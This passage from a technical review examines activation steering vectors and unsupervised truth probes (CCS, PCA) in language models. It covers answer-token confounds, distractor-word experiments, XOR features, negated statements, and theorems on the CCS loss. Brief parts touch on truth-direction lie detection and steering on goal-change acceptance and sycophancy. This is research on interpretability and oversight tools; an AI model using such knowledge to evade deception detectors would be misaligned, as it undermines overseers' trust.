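- Yuan and Vlachos fitted a linear map from Llama's activations to those of Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct and used it to transfer the vector. Qwen's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random map had no effect. The models may represent the answer words in similar ways, but a shared reasoning feature could transfer too.
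- A vector built after shuffling the success and failure labels also scored 100% on contradictions. Shuffling should cancel the answer word on average. A small chance remainder can still lie along the token direction, and rescaling the vector to a fixed length makes that remainder as strong as the original. Its sign would be random, however, so this control is hard to interpret.

Yuan and Vlachos did not report the most direct check, the cosine between the steering vector and the difference between the two labels' output weights.

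Some of their results fit the label explanation less well. They write that no steering strength restored contradictions without ruining entailments, but their table shows 100% accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. Accuracy falls to 68.3% only at 1.5, the strength they chose. The unsteered figure in the same column is 69.6%, which is Llama's accuracy on the full mixture of entailments and contradictions. If the other figures also refer to that mixture, a lower strength restored the contradictions without harming the entailments.

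A simple push towards one label could do this. Llama may score "contradiction" higher when it is correct than when it is not, but never high enough to choose it. Adding the right constant to that score would then correct the threshold, much as calibrated zero-shot answering does. So even if the vector only pushes towards one label, the model may already distinguish the two cases.

The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B are also difficult to explain by a constant push towards one label. Steering raised the model's accuracy on a test of family relations from 0% to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos attribute the gain to formatting, since the model had rarely given an answer in the required form. Its steered answers included both labels and were all correct, which a constant push towards one label cannot achieve.

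### Cross-rule transfer as a diagnostic

Yuan and Vlachos generalize their test into a procedure called cross-rule transfer. The researcher finds related types of problem on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate, applies the vector to all of them, and counts the new errors. The vector counts as a genuine repair if accuracy stays above 95%, and as a label override if accuracy falls and most errors consist of the target label. The test requires only the model's answers, and the type of error helps to distinguish a label override from general damage.

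Some test problems must have a correct answer other than the target label, because a vector that always produces "contradiction" would pass a test made only of contradictions. The model's initial accuracy must also reflect real ability. Llama scored 99.6% on entailments, but a model that always answers "entailment" would score 100% without reasoning. The fall to 40.4% therefore shows that the vector replaced one default answer with another, not that it damaged a working ability to reason. A stronger test would use a model that already gets both labels right on some types of problem.

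Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct did not meet the 95% requirement, but its result suggests the same conclusion. Its vector pushed answers towards "entailment", and accuracy on entailment problems rose from 45.2% to 74.2% as false contradictions fell from 270 to 129 out of 500. The two models' vectors pushed in opposite directions, each towards the label its model had missed.

### Whether randomising the answers is enough

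Answer letters cause the same problem as answer words. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer position always separate by whether the letter is "A" or "B". In suitable datasets they also separate by behaviour, but only from about a third of the way through the model's layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, refusal and non-refusal formed visible clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

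If a letter always has the same meaning in the training data, the vector can end up following the letter instead of the meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) using NormBank, a dataset about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed.

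With the original letters, the vectors raised the score of the target answer relative to its alternative by an average of 4.63. In the two reassignments that gave every meaning a new letter, the vectors still raised the relative score of the old target letter, by 3.00 and 3.07. They slightly lowered the relative score of the intended meaning, by 0.33 and 0.97. When Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, the effect carried over to the corresponding symbol. The vectors had therefore captured something more general than a single token, such as being the third label. A component with 15.4% of a vector's squared length retained 96.3% of this effect.

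The result varied between tasks. On MNLI the vectors also followed the letters on average, though not in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, they followed the meaning. Gao and colleagues used middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 and layers about three quarters of the way through the model for MNLI and NormBank. They found that the letter effect on NormBank appeared mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between tasks.

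One remedy is to randomise which letter stands for the wanted behaviour. In the worked example, random assignment leaves a token component of typical size 6/√*N* in the mean of *N* pairs, or 0.3 for 400 pairs, and exact balancing leaves none. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, split the letters equally in 40 datasets. They also balanced "yes" and "no" where those were the answers. They then measured steerability, how quickly the model's preference for the wanted answer rises as more of the vector is added.

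Steerability still depended on the answer token. Models were easier to steer on one dataset about accepting changes to their goals when the wanted answer was B, and on a dataset about self-awareness when it was A. Neither letter was easier to steer towards overall, but models were generally easier to steer towards "yes" than towards "no". These biases explained much of the variation between items in some datasets and little in others. Tan and colleagues conclude that simple debiasing of the dataset cannot fix the problem.

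Two explanations fit their data. The letter's effect on the activation may be larger when A is the wanted answer than when B is, so the two effects do not cancel completely even in balanced data. Or the vector may contain no letter component, and the model's later layers may respond to it differently depending on the answer. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by adding the vector to unrelated questions and checking whether it raises the score of one letter. Balancing is still worthwhile because it removes the average token component, but it does not guarantee that a vector works equally well for both answers.

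Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moved about a third of test items in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. They attribute this variation mainly to how consistently a dataset's difference vectors point in the same direction, so answer tokens are probably only part of the cause.

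### When the answer word is part of the behaviour

The answer word is always a confound for a truth direction, because whether "yes" is true depends on the question, but in steering it can be part of what the researcher wants. One question used by Panickssery and colleagues asks whether the model consents to using more slang, and the option for the wanted behaviour begins "Yes, I consent". A vector that makes the model say "yes" produces the wanted behaviour here. The letter in front of the option is unrelated to consent.

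Rephrasing the question can separate the word from the behaviour. If the researcher asks "Do you object to this change?", a model that accepts the change should answer "no". Adding a vector for acceptance should then make "no" more likely, while adding a vector for the word "yes" would make the model answer "yes" and so object.

Open-ended responses provide another test because they contain no answer letters. Panickssery and colleagues applied their vectors to open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate the behaviour out of 10. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the vector for preferring immediate rewards raised the average rating from 1.65 to 4.38, so it must contain more than a letter. The refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions from 0.74 to 0.89 but left the open-ended rating at 4.62. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice probability from 0.69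 to 0.62 but raised the open-ended rating from 0.58 to 1.26. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate or understate a vector's effect on behaviour.

Researchers could also extract the vector from free-form answers, but these differ by much more than a single letter. *AmbiSteer* (2026) tests both designs because letter pairs give a more controlled contrast, while free-form pairs are closer to the text that the researcher wants to steer. Leaving the answer out of the prompt does not remove the problem either. Gao and colleagues took their activations just before the answer, and their vectors still followed the letters, presumably because the model was already preparing its choice. A more thorough solution is to vary which token stands for which answer from item to item, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) does with a codebook.

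## Distractor words that appear in both halves of a pair

Balancing and normalisation deal with words that differ between the two halves of a pair, but a word that appears in both halves can also affect the extracted direction. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues reported an experiment in which the direction tracked such a word instead of the target feature, even though subtracting one half from the other should remove anything they share.

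### The banana and shed experiment

Farquhar's group ran Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The standard prompt showed a review and then gave its sentiment as "positive" in one half of the pair and "negative" in the other. The group split the reviews at random into two equal sets. They added "Banana" after the answer in both halves of each pair in one set, and "Shed" in the other set.

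They normalised activations from layer 30 of 80 and applied CCS, the top principal component, and k-means, which sorts the difference vectors into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds. With the standard prompts, all three methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well. With the modified prompts, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). The top component and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. Many CCS runs classified the added word perfectly and others did not, although the runs differed only in their starting weights.

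The activations still encoded sentiment. A plot of the top three components shows a prominent split by added word and a fainter one by sentiment, and logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports the same effect in Mistral-7B instead of Chinchilla, with random dictionary words in place of "Banana" and "Shed". CCS averaged 53% on sentiment and the top component 51%, while logistic regression reached 94%.

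### What the probe detects

A probe that only detected "Banana" could not explain the CCS result. It would output 1 for both halves of every "Banana" pair, giving a loss of 2, and 0 for both halves of every "Shed" pair, giving a loss of 1. It also would not classify anything, because the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ would be 0.5 for every pair.

A probe can avoid this loss by detecting whether the answer word and the added word match. Which combinations count as a match is arbitrary. Suppose that "positive" matches "Banana" and "negative" matches "Shed":

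| Answer word | Added word | Match | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | yes | 1 |
| negative | Banana | no | 0 |
| positive | Shed | no | 0 |
| negative | Shed | yes | 1 |

Within each pair the two outputs are opposite and confident, so the loss is zero. The averaged predictions are

"Banana" pair: (1 + (1 − 0)) / 2 = 1

"Shed" pair: (0 + (1 − 1)) / 2 = 0

The averaged prediction therefore equals the added word, even though the probe detects something else. Farquhar and colleagues designed the experiment after proving that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimise the CCS loss. The match probe is one example.

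Another probe with zero loss detects whether the truth of the text matches the added word. It gives opposite outputs to the two halves because one is true and the other false. Its averaged prediction depends on whether the correct answer matches the added word, so it predicts sentiment and the added word with about 50% accuracy each. The runs that classified "Banana" and "Shed" perfectly cannot have learned this probe. Some of the other CCS runs may have, but the published results are not enough to tell.

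A text in this dataset is true if its answer word matches the sentiment of the review. The sentiment, like the added word, is the same in both halves of a pair, so truth has the same structure as the match between the answer and the added word. Nothing in the CCS loss makes one match preferable to the other. CCS is supposed to find the match between the answer and the sentiment, but in the experiment it found the match between the answer and "Banana" or "Shed".

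### Why normalisation leaves the match in place

Normalisation removes the answer word because every "positive" half contains it. But the "positive" halves are split equally between those ending in "Banana" and those ending in "Shed". The match feature is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", so its average is zero and subtracting the average leaves it unchanged. The same happens in the "negative" halves.

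*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* derives this in a general form. Let *w* be the effect on the activation of changing "negative" to "positive", and *v* the effect of changing false to true. Number the distractors 1 and 2. Each distractor *j* may alter these two effects, by *w*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ. The difference vector for a pair that contains distractor *j* is then

*w* + *w*ⱼ ± (*v* + *v*ⱼ)

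with a plus sign if "positive" is the correct answer and a minus sign if it is not. The distractor's own effect is missing because it cancels. If the distractors and the correct answers are balanced and independent, the truth terms average zero and the mean difference is

*w* + ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂)

Subtracting this mean leaves

distractor 1: ½(*w*₁ − *w*₂) ± (*v* + *v*₁)

distractor 2: −½(*w*₁ − *w*₂) ± (*v* + *v*₂)

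The term ½(*w*₁ − *w*₂) has one sign for every pair with the first word and the opposite sign for every pair with the second, so a feature that both halves share has produced a feature that differs between them.

*Cluster-norm* starts its derivation from a model that stores the interaction along a separate direction, but the algebra holds whenever *w*₁ and *w*₂ differ, however slightly. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" moves the activation by 6.4 along some direction before "Banana" and by 5.6 before "Shed". The mean is 6, so the normalised differences are +0.4 and −0.4, and their sign identifies the added word. A language model is unlikely to compute exactly the same effect in both contexts, so some interaction will almost always survive.

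The interaction matters only if it is large enough. In the worked example, truth contributes ±2 to the normalised differences, so an interaction of ±0.4 would have little influence on the top component. The design used by Farquhar and colleagues makes a large interaction more likely because the added word comes after the answer. If they read the activation at the last token, as Burns and colleagues did, they read it at "Banana" or "Shed". Information about the answer has to reach that position from an earlier one, and this may happen quite differently for the two words.

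The design also uses only two words, which puts all the variance due to the interaction into a single direction. Suppose instead that the prompts contained *k* different words equally often, and that each altered the answer word's effect by the same amount in a direction perpendicular to the others. The interaction's largest variance along any one direction would then be proportional to 1/*k*. With 20 words it would be a tenth of what it is with two, so truth would be more likely to be the direction of largest variance. Adding words would not help if they fell into two broad kinds that the model treated differently, such as nouns and verbs.

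Truth is also more likely to be the top component when one distractor is much more common than the other. In the worked example, the interaction has a variance of 9 when both distractors are equally common. If one of them appears in a share *q* of the items, normalisation removes part of the interaction and leaves a variance of 36*q*(1 − *q*), which drops below truth's variance of 4 once *q* exceeds about 87%. Farquhar and colleagues concede that real datasets are unlikely to contain distractors as blatant as "Banana" and "Shed". But half of the questions in a dataset could easily begin with "What" and the other half with "Why".

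### The dispute over interaction features

The match explanation came out of an online argument that Marks (2024) recounts in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* Marks doubted the banana result when he first saw it, objecting that a probe for "Banana" would have a high CCS loss. Rohin Shah, who co-authored the experiment, replied that the probe had learned the exclusive-or (XOR) of the answer word and the added word. XOR is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, so it carries the same information as the match feature with the sign reversed.

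This answered the objection about the loss, but a linear probe cannot compute an XOR from the two features alone. If the answer word varies along one axis and the added word along another, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The two matching combinations lie at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, for an accuracy of 75%. To score higher, the probe needs activations in which the model has already combined the two features.

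Shah thought that models represent XORs because they are useful. If a model has separate directions for two binary features and their XOR, later layers can read any yes-or-no function of the two features linearly. He found this especially plausible for a statement followed by "yes" or "no", where the model has to combine the answer with the truth of the statement, and he had seen evidence for it in plots that the paper did not include. He guessed that such XOR representations were common, but did not claim that models have one for every pair of features.

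Marks found even a general tendency hard to believe, partly because it would imply so many features. From 20 features, a model could form 190 XORs of two features, and more than a million XORs if it also combined three or more. Representing them all would take an enormous amount of capacity.

His other reason was that probes often work on data unlike their training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for positive sentiment on texts that are all about sport. In these texts, sentiment and the interaction between sentiment and topic always have the same value, so training cannot separate them and the probe gives weight to both. On texts about other topics, the interaction reverses. If the two features are equally strong, their contributions cancel and the probe performs at chance. Any change of topic, style or format would reduce a probe to chance in this way, which is not what researchers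 usually find.

The argument depends on the assumption that the two features are equally strong. A difference-of-means probe weights each feature by its strength, so a feature's contribution to the score grows with the square of its strength. If sentiment has a strength of 2 and the interaction a strength of 1, a positive text scores 4 + 1 = 5 in the training data and 4 − 1 = 3 on a new topic. The margin shrinks by 40%, but the probe still classifies every text correctly. Shah made this point in reply, saying he expected basic features such as sentiment to be more salient than features derived from them, so that ordinary probes would mostly follow the basic ones.

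In a contrast pair, subtraction removes the distractor and normalisation removes the answer word, both of which are basic features. The remaining differences contain interactions with the answer word, including truth. The answer word's interaction with "Banana" therefore only has to be more salient than its interaction with the review's sentiment, which the model has to infer from a whole paragraph, and not more salient than a basic feature. Shah accordingly predicted that without normalisation, nearly all of the experiments would have produced a probe for the answer word.

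### Tests on statements about cities

Marks ran experiments to prove Shah wrong but concluded that Shah was right. He took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand." and about 1,500 negated ones such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each statement and its negation the same name. He then recorded Llama 2 13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

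The probe for the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'" was perfect or nearly perfect on the test statements, although this XOR has no obvious use to a language model. So were the probes for every other XOR tested. Test accuracy matters here because a probe on 5,120-dimensional activations could fit any labelling of the 2,400 training statements. The result was the same when the name came at the end, and when the statements were replaced with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

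In one variation, Marks copied the normalisation used for contrast pairs by splitting the statements into those with "not" and those without, then subtracting each group's average activation from its members. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR of "not" with "Alice" and with truth. This is direct evidence that a feature's interactions can still be detected after its average effect is removed.

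He also tested whether the XORs arise by chance in any large network. He shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the general statistics of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75%, the most a probe can score from the two features alone. The readable XOR therefore depends on something the model learns in training.

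Other attempts were less successful. A commenter who tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon product reviews on a different model got above 90% on each feature but no more than 75% on the XOR. Another found that Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and only at one stage of training. The Amazon result is the most relevant here because the banana experiment also used reviews. It suggests that an XOR may not be readable when one of the features takes some interpretation to detect. However, probing single texts is harder than probing normalised pairs, where the researcher has already subtracted the correct average for each answer word, so even a slight dependence on the distractor becomes readable.

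Marks's data also supports Shah's view that derived features are less salient. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements also worked on the "Bob" statements, as expected if truth interacts only weakly with the name.

### Why models represent interactions

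Usefulness alone does not explain why a model would compute the XOR of "true" and "banana", which has no apparent use. A defender of the usefulness explanation has to argue that a model computes many combinations early on, before it is clear which ones the text will require, and discards most of them later. One commenter on Marks's post suggested this and predicted that useless XORs should be rarer in models that have been compressed or trained to use few features, but nobody in the discussion tested the prediction.

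The main alternative is that interactions are a by-product of other computations. A transformer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it reads from. If the same part of the mechanism reads from both the answer word and the distractor, a strong response to one leaves less weight for the other. The effect of the answer word then depends on the distractor, even if the combination serves no function in the model. This dependence is enough to make *w*₁ and *w*₂ unequal.

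The shuffled network seems to count against this explanation, since it also mixes features but produced no readable XOR. A small experiment in the same discussion weakens that objection. A commenter passed artificial binary features through ten random layers and could read the XORs afterwards only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Copies help because a probe can compare one that the other feature has disturbed with one that it has not. Trained models may store more copies of each feature than shuffled ones do. Marks favored a related idea, that a probe can add up weak signals from many learned features that each happen to correlate with the XOR.

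*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows one way an XOR can appear as a side effect of useful computation. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, exactly three of which were active at a time. The network had 4,950 outputs but only 1,000 neurons. Every neuron contributed to every output, and each neuron gave each input a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25, in no particular pattern.

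For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to the weights they give to the first and the second input. Ignoring the interference from other inputs, their outputs are roughly as follows:

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | First positive, second negative | First negative, second positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
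| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout obtains AND by adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying the result by 4. Because the four columns are linearly independent, other weightings can produce every other function of the two inputs. For XOR, which the network was not trained to compute, the readout multiplies the inner two columns by 6.67 and the last column by −13.33.

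The XOR readout needs large weights. With one neuron in each class, the sum of its squared weights is 267, compared with 46 for reading the first input alone. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so when a basic feature and an XOR fit the training data equally well, the probe learns the basic one. Newgas gives this as the reason probes often generalise even though XORs are readable. He also notes that the error grows quickly as a single function takes more inputs, which suggests that XORs of many features are much harder to read than XORs of two. That would rule out most of the million combinations that worried Marks.

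The toy network shows only what is possible. Its inputs are clean and independent, and when ten or more of the 100 were active, it tended to use cruder solutions instead of this one. Still, this explanation fits the other evidence better than the idea that models compute XORs for their own sake. It explains why training matters, why the XORs are readable but weak, and why they include useless ones. None of the explanations predicts how large a particular interaction will be, and the top principal component depends on that size.

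### Negated statements

The word "not" is a distractor that occurs in ordinary text, and its interaction with truth has a natural meaning. Consider four statements about Paris:

| Statement | True | Contains "not" | City and country match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | no | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | no | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes | yes |
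| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | yes | yes | no |

The last column equals truth in statements without "not" and the opposite of truth in statements with it. It is the interaction between truth and negation, but a model could also look it up directly by checking whether Paris goes with France. This match may be the model's basic feature, and the model may have to derive truth by combining the match with "not".

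*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses this distinction to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements, those without "not", often fail on negated ones. The paper identifies two directions in the activations. True and false statements separate in the same way along the general truth direction, with or without "not". Their order along the polarity-sensitive direction reverses when the statements are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up both directions because the two features are identical in its training data.

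Bürger and colleagues found the same pair of directions in several Llama and Gemma models. They built a classifier from labelled statements of both kinds. It classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. They acknowledge that the general direction could be a combination of other features, so it could fail under a change they did not test.

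Their analysis of each model used a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer and found that the relation between the two directions changes with depth. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds.

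Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variance related to truth lay along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity-sensitive direction's share shrank. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

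These figures agree with the algebra for a sentiment probe on a new topic. On negated statements, the general feature adds to the score and the polarity-sensitive feature subtracts from it, each in proportion to its variance. The net effect is negative at layer 7, where the ranking is reversed, close to zero at layer 12, and positive in later layers. The algebra is only approximate for the logistic probes that Poulis and colleagues used. It also helps explain why Marks's probes transferred poorly from affirmative to negated statements at layer 14 of a 40-layer model, a similar depth.

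The early probes are better described as detecting whether the city and the country match. This requires factual knowledge, and the probes are wrong about negated statements only because the model has not yet taken "not" into account. Poulis and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, a surface feature, but that can't be quite right because polarity did not vary in their training statements, which were all affirmative.

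For contrast pairs, the consequences depend on how the researcher builds the pair. If both halves contain the same statement, followed by "true" in one and "false" in the other, any "not" appears in both, as "Banana" did. After normalisation, the top component can then track either whether the answer word agrees with the truth of the statement or whether it agrees with the match between city and country. If the second feature is stronger, as the variance figures suggest for early layers, the top component classifies affirmative statements correctly and negated ones incorrectly. On a dataset without negated statements, it would look like a perfect truth direction.

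If the halves are a statement and its negation, the match between city and country is the same in both, so subtraction removes it. Normalisation removes the average effect of "not", and truth remains as the interaction between the match and "not". These steps keep the polarity-sensitive direction out of the result, but in early layers they may leave very little of the truth signal. A researcher who has labels can use true-minus-false pairs, with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive feature contributes +2 to the affirmative differences and −2 to the negated ones, so it averages to zero.

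## Whether consistency or salience can pick out truth

After normalisation, the differences between the halves of contrast pairs can contain truth alongside other features, such as whether the answer matches an added word. A researcher without labels needs a rule for identifying which one is truth. Burns and colleagues relied on consistency and salience. Consistency requires that a statement and its negation receive opposite answers. Salience is the expectation that truth accounts for more of the variance in the difference vectors than anything else does.

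### Every labelling of the questions is consistent

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about the CCS loss. For the first, take any property that each question either has or lacks, however irrelevant. Write *h* = 1 for the questions that have it and *h* = 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with the outputs

*p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*

Theorem 1 states that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and that its averaged prediction for every question is *h*. The proof only requires putting these outputs into the definitions:

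consistency loss = (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*)² = 0, because one of the two is always 0

averaged prediction = (*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))) / 2 = *h*

Suppose that the property is naming an animal:

| Question | Correct answer | *h* | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
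| Do spiders have six legs? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe answers one question out of three correctly, or two if the researcher reverses its sign, and its loss is zero either way. Three questions can be labeled with 0 or 1 in eight ways, all with zero loss, and 1,000 questions can be labeled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. The CCS loss allows every labeling because it compares only the two halves of each pair, not different questions.

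The outputs in Theorem 1 are exactly 0 and 1, which a logistic probe can approach but not reach. Theorem 2 covers ordinary probes. Its construction starts with any probe and any labelling of the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the labelling, the construction replaces *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. The new probe gives exactly the chosen labels and has the same loss as the original.

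For example, a probe with *p*⁺ = 0.8 and *p*⁻ = 0.3 answers yes, with an averaged prediction of 0.75. After the replacement, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.7, and the averaged prediction is 0.25. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The confidence loss is also the same, at 0.04, if the researcher uses a symmetrical version, the square of the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The original version is low only when an output is near 0, so with it the total loss would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues treat this asymmetry as an accident of the formula. It makes 0.4 the best output for a probe that must always give the same one, and they see no reason to want such a bias.

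### What a linear probe can express and what training finds

The theorems prove that these probes exist as functions but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, not that a linear probe can compute those functions from a model's activations or that training would find them.

Requiring a probe to be linear restricts it only weakly on the training data. A dataset of *n* pairs contains 2*n* activations. If each activation has more than 2*n* dimensions, a linear probe can usually give them any combination of scores that normalisation allows. In Llama 2 13B, this applies to datasets of up to about 2,500 pairs. After normalisation, the scores of the "yes" halves must average zero, and so must those of the "no" halves, which rules out only the two labellings that give every question the same answer.

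Testing a probe on new questions narrows the candidates from every possible labelling to the features that the model represents. A probe that has fitted a random labelling has learned nothing that applies outside the training set. If a CCS probe classifies new questions well by some property, the model's activations must carry information about that property. However, the experiments with added words and negated statements show that several such features can be present at once.

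The choice among these candidates depends on the details of training. Farquhar and colleagues mention the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model as possible influences, and know of no robust argument that any of these favours truth.

Schouten and Bloem found that the consistency term does poorly by itself, then checked whether the trivial answer of 0.5 was the cause. A linear probe outputs 0.5 if its weights are zero or if the training activations do not vary along its direction. They ruled out both cases by fixing the length of the weights and discarding the directions without variance. The consistency term alone still reached only 67% accuracy on statements about cities and 64% on Amazon reviews, where full CCS reached 93%.

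Consistency is easy to achieve along a direction with low variance, because both halves of a contrast pair score close to zero and their scores nearly cancel, whatever the direction represents. On film reviews, the probes that Schouten and Bloem trained with the consistency term alone had almost no component along the directions of highest variance. Probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

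### Low CCS loss and high variance

An identity in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* makes the connection between CCS and variance explicit. Choose a direction, and let *X* be the score of the "yes" half along it and *Y* the score of the "no" half. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

variance of (*X* − *Y*) = (mean of *X*² + mean of *Y*²) − 2 × (mean of *XY*)

The first brackets hold the confidence part, which is large when the scores are far from zero. The rest is the consistency part, which is positive when the two halves tend to have scores of opposite sign. PCA on the difference vectors maximises the sum of these two parts.

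In the worked example with four features, the normalised halves are (*a*, 0, 2*h*, 1.5*h*) and (−*a*, 0, 2*h*, −1.5*h*), where *a* is again the correct answer and *h* the distractor. The identity gives:

| Direction | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distractor | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Interaction | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

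The distractor has the largest confidence part, but its scores have the same sign in both halves, so its consistency part cancels the gain. Consistency therefore excludes a strong feature here that has nothing to do with the answer. It cannot separate truth from the interaction, because both take exactly opposite values in the two halves and differ only in strength.

CCS also favors the interaction over truth. With weights of length 1, a probe along the truth direction outputs 0.73 and 0.27 for the two halves of a pair and has a loss of 0.072. A probe along the interaction outputs 0.82 and 0.18 and has a loss of 0.033. Both directions are local minima, so turning the probe slightly away from either one raises the loss. Training can therefore end at either one, depending on the random start, whereas PCA always returns the interaction. This would explain why CCS runs that differed only in their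 starting weights gave such different results when Farquhar and colleagues added distractor words. Keeping only the lowest-loss run, as Burns and colleagues did, would tend to select the interaction.

### How closely the two methods agree

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the top principal component was roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, according to a calculation that Farquhar and colleagues cite. This ratio slightly overstates how close the two methods are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Counting only accuracy above chance gives about 91%. On Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA did as well as CCS or better and depended less on the random seed.

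They also compared the predictions of CCS and PCA item by item. If two methods are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of items (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). In every combination of model and dataset, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, so they tended to make the same errors.

The variance identity shows that PCA on difference vectors, like CCS, favours consistent directions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition does little, on the grounds that PCA does not use it. A better conclusion is that most of the benefit of consistency comes from building contrast pairs and subtracting them, and that the CCS loss adds little. The practical result is the same, since neither method can select truth over a stronger feature that also reverses between the halves.

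PCA and CCS can still disagree. PCA adds confidence and consistency, so a large value of one can make up for a low value of the other. Suppose that along one direction, each half of a pair is equally likely to score +3 or −3, independently of the other half. Along the truth direction, one half scores +2 and the other −2, with either order equally likely. The difference between the halves has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18 along the first direction and 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 along the truth direction, so PCA chooses the first. CCS rejects it because both halves get the same confident answer in half of the pairs.

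Something like this may have happened when Schouten and Bloem read activations at the full stop after the answer. On a set of comparisons, the top component was 56% accurate and the median CCS run was 92% accurate. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 53% and 93%. Truth lay along the fourth component for the comparisons and the second for the reviews. Schouten and Bloem suggest that the top component had high variance overall, whether or not the halves of each pair were consistent along it.

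Their solution is to rank directions by the consistency part alone, which they can calculate exactly without a random start. This gave 93% on both datasets. In the worked example, this ranking would still put the interaction first, by 4.5 to 2, because the consistency part also grows with a feature's strength. Schouten and Bloem's second version divides by the variance of the activations, which removes the effect of strength. Truth, the interaction and every mixture of the two then tie with a perfect score, so a measure of pure consistency gives the researcher no basis for choosing among them.

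Changing the loss has also had modest effects. Fry (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss with one called midpoint-displacement. One setting of its parameter gave weights very similar to those of CCS, and another may have improved accuracy.

### Salience in ordinary datasets

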